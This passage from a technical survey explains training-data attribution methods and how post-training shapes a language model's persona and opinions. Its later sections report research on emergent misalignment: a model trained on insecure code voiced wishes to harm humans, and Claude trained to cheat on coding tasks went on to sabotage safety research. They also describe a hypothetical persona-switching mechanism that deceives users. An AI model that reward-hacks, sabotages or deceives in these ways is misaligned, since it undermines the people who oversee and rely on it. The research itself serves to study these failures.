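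Word-for-word matching is even less informative about values. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements that a version of OLMo had made in several languages. Few of the model's words matched the training data in any language. Of the matching words, 86% were in its intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. Decisions are probably short, so the 1% doesn't show that they are more original than the reasoning.

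Finding documents that support an answer requires a different kind of search. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier tested search methods on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, so they knew which article held each answer. They added decoys that covered the same topic but left out the crucial facts. The best ordinary search method placed the right article in its top ten 35% of the time, compared with 52% for a ranking program they trained for the task. However, an article that supports an answer may not have caused the model to give it.

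### Estimating the effect of one document

The direct test of whether a document caused an output is to retrain the model without that document. Chang and colleagues' corpus has 365 million passages, so testing each one would take as many training runs. An influence function instead uses the trained model to estimate the result of retraining. The statistician Frank Hampel published the idea in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

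The derivation begins by giving one training example, z, a little extra weight, ε, in the average loss that training minimises. With n examples, ε = 0 is ordinary training, while ε = −1/n cancels z's share of the average and so removes it. At the minimum, the gradients balance:

average gradient of all examples + ε × gradient of z = 0

If ε changes slightly, the model's weights have to shift to restore the balance. The size of the shift depends on the curvature, H, which is the rate at which the average gradient changes as the weights move. The shift must satisfy H × shift = −ε × gradient of z. Dividing by the curvature and setting ε to −1/n gives:

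shift after removing z ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × gradient of z

The last step converts the shift in weights into an effect on one particular output, the query. The gradient of the query's loss gives the change in that loss for each unit of shift, so:

change in query loss ≈ (1/n) × gradient of query × H⁻¹ × gradient of z

A positive result means that the model would be worse at the query without z, so z helped.

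A model that estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is simple enough to check by hand. It has a single weight, θ, and its loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)², so the gradient is θ − z and the curvature is 1. Training sets θ to 4, the mean. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will shift θ by (1/5) × (−6) = −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true shift is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5.

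| Number removed | Gradient | Predicted shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −6 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

The formula gets the ranking right but makes every shift a fifth too small. It uses the curvature for all five numbers, but the four that remain contribute a curvature of only 4/5, so the shift should be −1.2 divided by 4/5, or −1.5, rather than −1.2. With a million numbers, the error would be only one part in a million.

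If the query is how well the model predicts a new observation of 0, the query's gradient is 4, and the formula predicts that removing the 10 will reduce the loss by 4 × 1.2 = 4.8. The loss actually falls from 8 to 3.125, a reduction of 4.875. This prediction is more accurate than the one for the shift because two errors nearly cancel. The formula underestimates the shift, which makes the predicted reduction too small, but it also doesn't account for the loss levelling off as the estimate approaches 0, which makes the predicted reduction too large.

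A language model doesn't meet the conditions of the derivation. Training normally stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss may have zero or negative curvature in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse. Researchers therefore adjust H before inverting it, which also changes what the formula estimates. They mostly use the results to rank documents rather than to predict exact changes.

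### Ten copies of one page

Even an exact calculation of each document's effect can mislead if documents repeat each other. Suppose ten pages describe the same festival costume, and a model can name the costume if it was trained on at least five of them. Removing any one page leaves nine, so the model can still name the costume, and each page's individual effect is zero. The ten effects add up to zero, but if the developer removes all ten pages, the model can no longer name the costume.

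The influence function has the same problem because it estimates the effect of removing one example at a time. Shapley's method averages each page's contribution over all the orders in which the pages could be added. It would give each page a tenth of the credit, since each is equally likely to be the fifth one added. But it requires knowing how the model would behave if trained on many different combinations of pages, which normally means training it on each combination.

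### Three shortcuts for the curvature

The curvature is a single number for the mean of five numbers, but for a model with 8 billion weights it is a table with an entry for every pair of weights. That table has about 64 quintillion entries, which no computer can store or invert.

The curvature matters because it shows how strongly the rest of the data constrain each weight. Suppose a model had only two weights, one for encyclopedic style and one for kimonos. Many documents affect the style, so the curvature is 10 for the style weight and 1 for the kimono weight. A query about kimonos in encyclopedic style has the gradient (1, 1). An encyclopedia article about tractors has the gradient (5, 0), and a chatty page about kimonos has (0, 2). Without the curvature, the tractor article scores 5 and the kimono page scores 2. Dividing each weight's contribution by its curvature lowers the tractor article's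 score to 0.5 and leaves the kimono page's score at 2.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared three approximations:

| Method | What it uses in place of the full curvature | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| GradSim | Nothing, so all directions count equally | None |
| TrackStar | A measure of which directions the gradients of training examples and queries have in common | One pass over the training gradients |
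| K-FAC | Two small tables for each layer of the network | One pass over the training data |

All three methods first compress each gradient with a random projection, which represents it with fewer numbers while roughly preserving how it compares with other gradients. Chang and colleagues kept 65,536 numbers per gradient. The methods also scale the compressed gradients to the same magnitude, so that a document doesn't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

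TrackStar reduces the influence of directions that appear strongly in many gradients. It includes the queries in this calculation because they often share a template, such as "is located in the following country". Without this adjustment, the method tends to retrieve documents that merely resemble the template. Chang and colleagues' version also divides the gradient for each model weight by that gradient's typical size, but Sindlinger and colleagues left out this step.

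K-FAC estimates the curvature from the model's own predictions. It treats layers as if they didn't interact and assumes that, within a layer, the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature table has a trillion entries, but under these assumptions K-FAC needs only two tables with a million entries each. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects part of the error caused by the independence assumption.

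Tests on small sets of documents can make such methods look much better than they are. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, a predecessor of TrackStar, with 300 wrong candidates per fact, it scored 0.401 for ranking the right sentence, where 1 means always placing it first. With 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001.

### A controlled test

Sindlinger and colleagues wanted to know whether influence functions find the training text that really taught a model something. Their test has three steps:

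1. Isolate a property by removing from the corpus all the sentences that contain it, as far as a filter can identify them.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Apply the influence function to these questions and count how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences are among those removed in step 1.

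They trained models of the same type as GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts linking two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. For grammar, the model had to give a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. For a fact, it had to choose the right answer from up to 60 candidates in each of three wordings. They included only facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the corpus. For each learned fact, they removed sentences that mentioned both entities, and those that mentioned only one unless that entity was very common.

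The table shows the results for the largest grammar model and the two models tested on facts. Precision is the share of removed sentences in the top ten, using the best of the three approximations.

| Property | Accuracy with the sentences | Accuracy without them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
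| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, public-domain and openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Removing the sentences reduced accuracy on facts by only 3.7 and 3.2 points, but these net figures understate how many facts the models lost. The model trained on openly licensed text lost 52 of the roughly 113 facts it had learned (46%), and the Wikipedia model lost 261 of about 660 (40%). The net declines over the same questions were only about 22 and 103 facts, so the models must also have gained about 30 and 158 others.

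Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to competition among the possible answers. If the full model wrongly answers "Warsaw" when asked for the Czech capital, removing sentences about Warsaw may make that answer less likely, so that the second model answers "Prague" without having learned anything new about it. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss both effects.

More than half of the learned facts survived the removal. Some entities may have remained in the corpus under names the filter didn't recognise, and a model can sometimes guess an answer from related facts. For very common entities, such as France, sentences that mentioned only that entity also stayed in the corpus.

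The researchers found that only 19% of the sentences K-FAC ranked highest for facts in the Wikipedia model contained both entities, while 66% contained just one, such as Paris without France. These single-entity sentences may still belong near the top, since Nadkarni and colleagues' retraining experiments suggested that documents with only one of the entities also help a model learn a fact. A sentence about Paris alone might help by making "Paris" a more likely answer in general.

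Some of the high rankings probably come from the method itself. About 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling gradients to equal length gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

For grammar, many of the top sentences outside the removed set were related to the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", because both connect the boy with a masculine word. Sindlinger and colleagues did not test the effect of these related sentences by retraining without them. They cite a parallel study by William Dai and colleagues, which removed influential sentences that a grammatical filter had missed. This lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did.

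K-FAC was best at all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was slightly better at facts, and GradSim was generally the weakest. BM25 found the reflexive sentences perfectly but did worse than the best influence function on facts. This doesn't contradict Chang and colleagues, because the new test ranked sentences by the difference between their scores for a right and a wrong answer. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", BM25's difference depends almost entirely on the words "France" and "Germany", so "Paris" has little effect on the ranking.

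A user who wants to trace an answer may not know which wrong answer to compare it with. Ranking training documents by the right answer alone gave similar results for facts and two of the grammatical patterns, but the comparison was essential for the reflexive pattern and the one with "anymore".

These results come from one training run per setting, and the methods searched only a sample of 5 million ordinary sentences plus the relevant ones. A full corpus has many more sentences that could outrank the relevant ones. Using larger models doesn't seem to solve the problem. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Laura Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

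### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Someone who wants to know how a model formed its concept of a kimono would need to trace more than one sentence about kimonos. The gradient of a single answer also depends on its wording, names and incidental details. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced it with the gradient of a concept's strength inside the network. They represented a concept as a direction, v, similar to a steering vector. If a is the model's internal representation of a text, the strength of the concept is v · a, the extent to which a points in that direction. The new score is:

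concept influence = gradient of (v · a) × H⁻¹ × gradient of the training example

They tried this on a model that had learned harmful behaviour from deliberately flawed examples and had given violent advice about revenge in an answer that also happened to mention identity checks and privacy. An ordinary influence function found groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When they used a direction for "evil" as the query, the method found examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

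The researchers then checked the rankings by retraining. They used four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained faults such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the model's "evil" score on all four, and concept influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. For insecure code, training on the whole mixture gave a score of around 1%, and training only on the highest-ranked examples gave a score about ten times as high.

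A much faster method skips the gradients and measures only v · a for each training example. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for concept influence. It did well when the flawed examples resembled the behaviour being tested but sometimes failed completely when they were mistakes in mathematics. It estimates how strongly an example already expresses the concept, but not what training on that example would change. Kowal and colleagues tested "evil" and flattery, not cultural concepts. In principle, the method could use a direction for Japanese clothing, but if that direction also represented clothing in general, the method would find documents about T-shirts.

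In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) instead traced induction heads, parts of a model that continue repeated patterns. If "obi" followed "silk" earlier in a text, these heads make "obi" more likely the next time "silk" appears. The researchers used a measure of this copying as the query and calculated influence only for the weights of the head being traced. The highest-ranked training text included XML files, mathematical typesetting code and meaningless repeated strings.

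When Chen and colleagues removed the highest-scoring training samples, up to 10% of the total, the heads formed more slowly in small Pythia models. Repeating those samples made the heads form faster. Removing or repeating random samples had neither effect, so the method had found text that influenced the component. But the heads eventually reached about the same strength in every version, and they still developed to some extent when the researchers excluded 95% of the samples at random. The ability therefore came from repetition throughout the corpus, and the selected samples affected how quickly it developed.

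### Tracing social reasoning to parts of a corpus

Some abilities may depend on too many documents for a list of the ten most influential to be useful. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) grouped documents by topic and format into 576 categories, such as forum discussions about social life. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, 5.7 million in total. They used TrackStar to estimate each document's influence on OLMo 3's answers to four tests, then averaged the scores within each category.

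Answers to SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, relied on different text from answers to the other tests. Literature, text about social life, and customer-support and question-and-answer pages had a positive influence on these answers. Technical documentation was more important for tests of science reasoning, scientific knowledge and social-science knowledge. A model's knowledge of sociology may therefore come from different documents than its ability to tell why someone feels embarrassed.

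To test these associations, the researchers made the model unlearn either the most influential documents on a topic or random ones on the same topic. Unlearning means further training that worsens the model's performance on chosen documents and is meant to preserve its other abilities. Unlearning the influential documents clearly did more damage to SocialIQA scores than unlearning random ones. The evidence for this difference was weaker for scientific knowledge, and the difference was not significant for social-science knowledge. Unlearning the influential documents did slightly less damage to science reasoning than unlearning random ones.

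Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, mentions only the successful result in its account of the study, *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). Together, the four tests support the method for social reasoning, but not as a general way to find the source of an ability. Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for retraining because it changes a finished model, while a model that had never read the documents would have developed differently from the start.

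### Can better methods deal with repetition?

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse influence methods perform when many training documents teach the same fact. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as that a function always returns a particular value, and varied how many differently worded documents taught each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK recovered the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it recovered fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC's recovery rate fell from 70% to 45%.

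The researchers found that most of the evidence in a document was concentrated in a few tokens, and that averaging over the whole document obscured it. The standard loss adds to the problem because its gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Once the model has learned a fact and predicts it with a probability of 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth of its maximum size, even at the token that states the fact.

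Yu and colleagues removed the factor 1 − p and used only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In a test with 50 documents per fact and many decoys, this raised the recall of a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%. They also tested the new loss on an existing set of facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. Accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the revised one. The choice of tokens mattered much less in this second test. In practice, users would have to decide how many tokens to count without knowing the right documents.

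These changes help find documents that repeat a fact, but they don't show how much each one contributed. Grouping documents doesn't fully solve this either. Matlin and colleagues averaged the estimated effects of individual documents, so if every estimate in a group is zero, the group's average is also zero. Their unlearning experiment is better suited to repetition because it changes many documents at once.

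### Predicted effects and real ones

Another objection is that removing highly ranked examples may not change a model as predicted. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to encourage this most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects in four models, sometimes in the wrong direction.

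Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better than removing them. When the researchers replaced the answers with refusals, the models refused more often, and the effect was larger than from rewriting random examples. The rankings were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but they didn't reliably predict the effect of removal. Kowal and colleagues had more success with removal, perhaps because half of their training data was deliberately flawed. In ordinary fine-tuning data, many examples may each have a mild influence, so the remaining ones can make up for those removed.

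Randomness makes the effect of removing a document even harder to predict, because changing the random seed may alter a model more than removing one document does. One response is to study a particular training run instead of all the runs that could have happened. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) follow the recorded sequence of training steps and estimate what would have changed if one example had been missing from one step. This method does not assume that training reached a minimum.

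Earlier methods of this kind assumed a simpler procedure for updating the weights than AdamW, the one most developers use. Deng and colleagues included AdamW's actual updates and compared the estimates with the results of retraining. For GPT-2 with a small learning rate, the rank correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.84. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the correlation after the correction ranged from 0.28 to 0.67 and was highest at the smallest learning rate. Errors also accumulate with every training step after the model reads a document, so estimates are less reliable for documents read early in a long pretraining run. The method also can't show whether the same document would matter in a new run with a different seed.

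Retraining remains the most direct check, though it takes a lot of compute. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reduced the compute needed by running ten experiments within one training run. They reproduced several earlier findings about memorisation and contaminated data with models of up to 2.7 billion weights, trained on 210 billion tokens. Researchers must plan the experiments before training, so they can't use this method to explain an unexpected answer from an existing model.

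### When the corpus is closed

All these methods require access to the training documents. If a developer publishes a model's weights but not its corpus, outsiders can calculate the gradient of an answer but can't compare it with the gradients of the training documents. They can search the public web for pages that match or support the answer, but they won't know whether the developer kept those pages, filtered them out or never downloaded them.

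Researchers usually respond by studying a fully open model. Matlin and colleagues chose OLMo 3 because its data, intermediate versions and evaluation tools are all public. The project still took about 37,000 hours of computing on advanced graphics processors, even though they analysed less than half a percent of the distinct documents. Ai2 notes that this kind of research had previously happened mostly inside large companies with private data.

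Researchers can use an open model to learn which kinds of documents can produce a behaviour, but not to establish which documents produced it in a closed model, whose training text may have differed in languages, filtering and order. Suppose they find that translated shopping pages led OLMo to describe Koreans as wearing kimonos. This would be a reasonable explanation to test if a closed model made the same mistake, but only its developer, or an auditor with access to the corpus, could check whether it was trained on those pages.

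## How post-training changes a model's character and values

A base model can continue a museum label about a kimono, a shop listing for one, or a teenager's complaint about having to wear one. To predict each text well, it has to pick up how the writer talks and what the writer knows and wants. Post-training makes the model write mostly as one speaker, an assistant who answers politely and at some length, and it can also give that speaker opinions.

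Marks and colleagues explain this change with the persona selection model. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, from real people to robots in films, and post-training then refines one of them. A user who chats with an assistant is talking to this character, and can predict its answers by asking what the character would do. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers.

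### Training examples as evidence about a character

On this account, pretraining does not determine what kind of character the assistant is. Marks and colleagues describe each post-training example as evidence for the characters most likely to have given that answer. For example, a developer might train a model on a reply that adds a security hole to a program when the user didn't ask for one. The table applies Bayes' rule to this example, using invented figures.

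| Who the assistant might be | Probability before | Chance of adding the hole | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful programmer | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 | 9% |
| A careless programmer | 9% | 5% | 0.0045 | 43% |
| A saboteur | 1% | 50% | 0.0050 | 48% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.0104. A saboteur would also do harm outside programming, so training on flawed code alone should make the model's other answers more harmful.

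In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained on insecure code produced statements about wanting to harm humans or take over the world. They named this effect emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues cite a similar result at Anthropic, where training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research.

A remedy that fits this account is to have the user's message ask for insecure code. All three characters would then write it. If each has the same chance of doing so, say 80%, the probabilities of the three characters stay at 90%, 9% and 1%. When researchers changed the requests in this way and kept the same flawed code, the models did not become broadly misaligned. This counts against the simpler explanation that flawed code corrupts a model whatever the context.

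Other results involve harmless behavior. Betley's team trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it also answered unrelated questions as if it were still the nineteenth century, for example by giving 38 as the number of US states. Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had not trained it on any examples of German replies. Searching the training data for German replies would have missed the cause.

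The account predicts the direction of a change better than its size. If saboteurs start at 0.01% in the table instead of 1%, and careless programmers at 9.99%, the saboteur ends up at 0.8% and the careless programmer at 84%. The saboteur's probability has risen 84-fold, but a developer might see only sloppier work. Nobody knows the true starting figures for a base model, and most insecure code is presumably written by mistake. The persona selection model could therefore have explained a careless model almost as easily as a malicious one. Using it to predict results before an experiment would test it better than using it to explain them afterwards.

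### Characters left over from pretraining

Some behaviour looks as if it came from a stock character. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example of a disastrous goal in stories about AI takeover. Claude's post-training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. But the researchers' opening words already implied a secret goal, so the result shows that the model took a suitable one from these stories, and is not evidence that it had been pursuing that goal. Without any such prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote as if it were human when asked why humans crave sugar, referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

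Researchers have also found signs inside the network that post-training reuses what the model learned in pretraining. Miles Wang and colleagues identified a feature in GPT-4o that became more active when emergent misalignment appeared. Strengthening or weakening it changed how often the model misbehaved. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the assistant from other personas. It already existed in base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

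Marks and colleagues gathered these results to support their own account. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) independently tested part of that account by following four traits (evil, flattery, rudeness and humour) through the training of OLMo 3. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had them continue stories about a character called Alex, who might find a neighbour's lost wallet. Alex meant to cause harm in one version and was harmless in the other. The researchers calculated a steering vector from the two versions, as Veselovsky and colleagues had done for countries.

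The first vectors worked after 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end. Vectors taken from early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, although they pointed in a rather different direction from later ones (a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means identical). Repeating the experiment with Apertus gave broadly similar results.

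Post-training changed how strongly the vectors could steer the model. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the vector for rudeness, while preference optimisation weakened those for evil and flattery. None of the traits disappeared, which suggests that post-training mostly weakened them. However, a vector that remains after post-training shows only that the model can still represent the trait, not that its ordinary answers come from a simulated character.

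*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added text about a persona with the desired values to the training data from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies a character and post-training brings it out. It also means a test of the base model can miss the effect of a change to the pretraining data.

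However, some of what post-training teaches is new. Marks and colleagues mention features that exist only in post-trained models and are often connected with refusing requests. These made up less than 1% of features in one study, but that may be an underestimate if reused features are easier for researchers to recognise.

### Is there anything behind the character?

Some people picture a language model as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. In this view, the network has its own goals and plays the assistant only while doing so serves those goals. If that were true, knowing everything about the assistant would not be enough to predict what the system does. At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system, which runs the character but has no goals of its own.

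Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who lies. Or, whenever the Olympics come up, it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know about them. The system would then mislead users even though neither character is dishonest, and checking the characters for dishonesty would find nothing.

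The available evidence doesn't settle the matter. Outside the usual chat format, post-trained models mostly continue text as base models do. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers of a conversation, it treated the sentence as part of a programmer's notebook file and completed the file. This is hard to reconcile with a hidden agent that pursues the same aims everywhere.

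Another experiment is harder to reconcile with a neutral engine. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in the user's voice saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability puzzle about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence about how the coin had landed, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. In many variants of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The assistant's preferences had therefore affected text in the user's voice. The network itself may have acquired these preferences, or post-training may have spread the character's traits to everything the model writes, and the result is consistent with either explanation.

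Marks and colleagues are confident that the persona selection model explains an important part of how assistants behave, but they don't know how complete it is or how long it will hold. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman chess and Go players from random weights, without starting from human characters. Enough reinforcement learning might do something similar in a language model. Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had no sense that their account was becoming less useful, but they did not measure this.

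### Which stage sets a model's opinions

Even if post-training selects a character, we still need to find out which opinions come with it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured opinions as stances on 11 topics, using 550 questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The researchers generated five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The researchers repeated this throughout post-training to see when the stances changed.

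Bhatia and colleagues found that the values a model expressed changed early in supervised fine-tuning, in a direction that depended on the training examples. When they trained a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of a supportive answer by 15. WildChat probably had this effect because GPT-3.5 often avoided taking sides. A developer who uses such data may be copying another company's decisions about controversial subjects.

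Preference optimisation usually changed much less. The researchers tried three methods on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, and most stances on abortion, immigration and climate change moved by 13 points or less. However, one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points and on immigration by 18. These results fit the paper's claim that preference optimisation "rarely realigns" a model's values.

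Preference optimisation usually has little effect on a model's values because of the data used. If both answers in a pair are cautiously neutral about immigration and the preferred one is just better organised, the model can learn to organise its answers but not which stance to take on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. When they built pairs with clearly different values, preference optimisation reshaped the model's stances, and different algorithms gave different results on the same pairs.

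### Training on a known mixture of opinions

Real post-training datasets contain opinions in unknown proportions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used American survey questions to build datasets with controlled proportions. They compared two groups at a time: Democrats and Republicans, university graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They treated each group's most common answer as its opinion and kept only questions on which the two groups' answers fell on opposite sides of the scale.

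This left 200 questions for the two parties. The researchers reworded half of them in 25 ways each, which gave 2,500 training examples, and kept the other half to test whether a preference carried over to new questions. They then made 11 versions of the training data that differed only in the answers, with the share from the first group rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

The researchers trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. Each went through five training paths, all of which began with supervised fine-tuning. To measure the result, they first calculated an agreement score:

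agreement = answers matching group 1 ÷ (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic. On 100 questions, the model gives the Democratic answer 81 times, the Republican answer 9 times and some other answer 10 times. Leaving out the other answers, its agreement with Democrats is 81 / 90, or 0.9. The amplification score is this agreement minus the Democratic share of the training answers, which is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If Democrats supply less than half of the training answers, the agreement is subtracted from the share instead, so a positive score always means that the model favours the larger group more than the data do.

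The table averages the amplification scores over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unbalanced mixtures from 10% to 90%. The highest possible average is 25 points. In the longer paths, only the last stage used the unbalanced data.

| Training path | Average on trained questions | Lowest and highest of nine combinations | Average on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 | −5.0 |
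| Fine-tuning, preference optimisation | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 | −6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, preference optimisation, reinforcement learning | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 | −10.3 |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference optimisation | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 | −8.8 |

Amplification appeared in 44 of 45 results on questions that the training had covered, with Qwen3 on education the only exception. On new questions, the models still leaned towards the group that dominated the data, but less than the data did. Amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues mixed general tasks into the training data. It largely vanished when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Agreement then roughly matched the proportions in the data, so the models had still learned whom to agree with.

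Part of the amplification may come from the scoring method. The researchers recorded only each model's most probable answer. A model that had learned the 70% mixture perfectly would give every Democratic answer a probability of 0.7, so its recorded answer would always be the Democratic one and its agreement score would be 1. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities and the groups' full survey results. Amplification shrank for all five paths, most of all for supervised fine-tuning alone, but did not disappear.

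That check doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an option, and the perfectly trained model again gives it a probability of 0.7. The model is 0.15 away from the Democrats and 0.25 away from the Republicans. The difference, 0.10, equals the distance between the parties, so agreement is again at its maximum of 1. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the models exaggerated what they had learned. Either way, people using a system that always gives its most probable answer will see little of the minority's opinion.

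### Why the method and the order matter

Supervised fine-tuning has its lowest loss when the model gives each answer the probability it has in the training data. The starting point makes no difference to that target. Preference optimisation, in the form that Liu and colleagues used (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from the start of the stage. If the pairs contradict each other, so that a share s of them prefers the Democratic answer, the loss is lowest when:

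ln(new odds ÷ starting odds) = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ β

The odds are those of the Democratic answer against the Republican one, and β, here 0.1, controls how far the model may move. If s is 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.85 / 0.1, or about 8.5, and the odds grow by a factor of about 4,800. In practice, training stops well before this point, but the formula shows how a modest majority in the data can become near-certainty in the model. If s is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0 and the odds do not change.

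In the reinforcement learning stage (a method called GRPO), the model writes eight answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. If all eight choose the same option, their scores hardly differ and the model learns little. Liu and colleagues suggest that this explains why the order of the stages matters. Preference optimisation makes a model very confident, so its answers vary little in a later round of reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning comes first, preference optimisation is still fully effective because its training pairs don't depend on what the model writes.

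### Which preferences later training could undo

A developer who discovers a bias might try to remove it with another round of training. Liu and colleagues tested this with 11 versions of Llama 3.1 whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99. They trained each version further on each of the 11 mixtures and looked for one that brought agreement back to 0.5.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning always succeeded, with a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. Preference optimisation on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, as the formula implies. If a model's odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the Democratic answer, making them even takes about 61% Republican answers under the formula. In the experiment too, offsetting the strongest preferences took a clear majority of opposing opinions.

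Paths with both preference optimisation and reinforcement learning were the hardest to correct. When reinforcement learning came last, no mixture restored balance for 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 Qwen3 versions and 8 OLMo 2 versions. A model that never gives the Republican answer cannot be rewarded for it. When preference optimisation came last, correction failed for 3 Llama versions, 7 Qwen3 versions and no OLMo 2 versions, so the outcome also depends on the base model. The path with the least amplification was therefore among the worst at removing an existing preference.

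Two models that give the same answers can also respond differently to attempts to change those answers. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that favoured Democrats after three stages and tried to push them towards Republican answers. The table shows how many of their Democratic answers changed.

| Preference after the first stage | Changed by a prompt to ignore earlier instructions | Changed by further fine-tuning |
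|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54% | 41% |
| Democratic | 11% | 28% |
| Republican | 6% | 83% |

Models that had once favoured Republicans resisted the prompt but were by far the easiest to retrain. An auditor would not detect this history by asking a finished model for its opinions.

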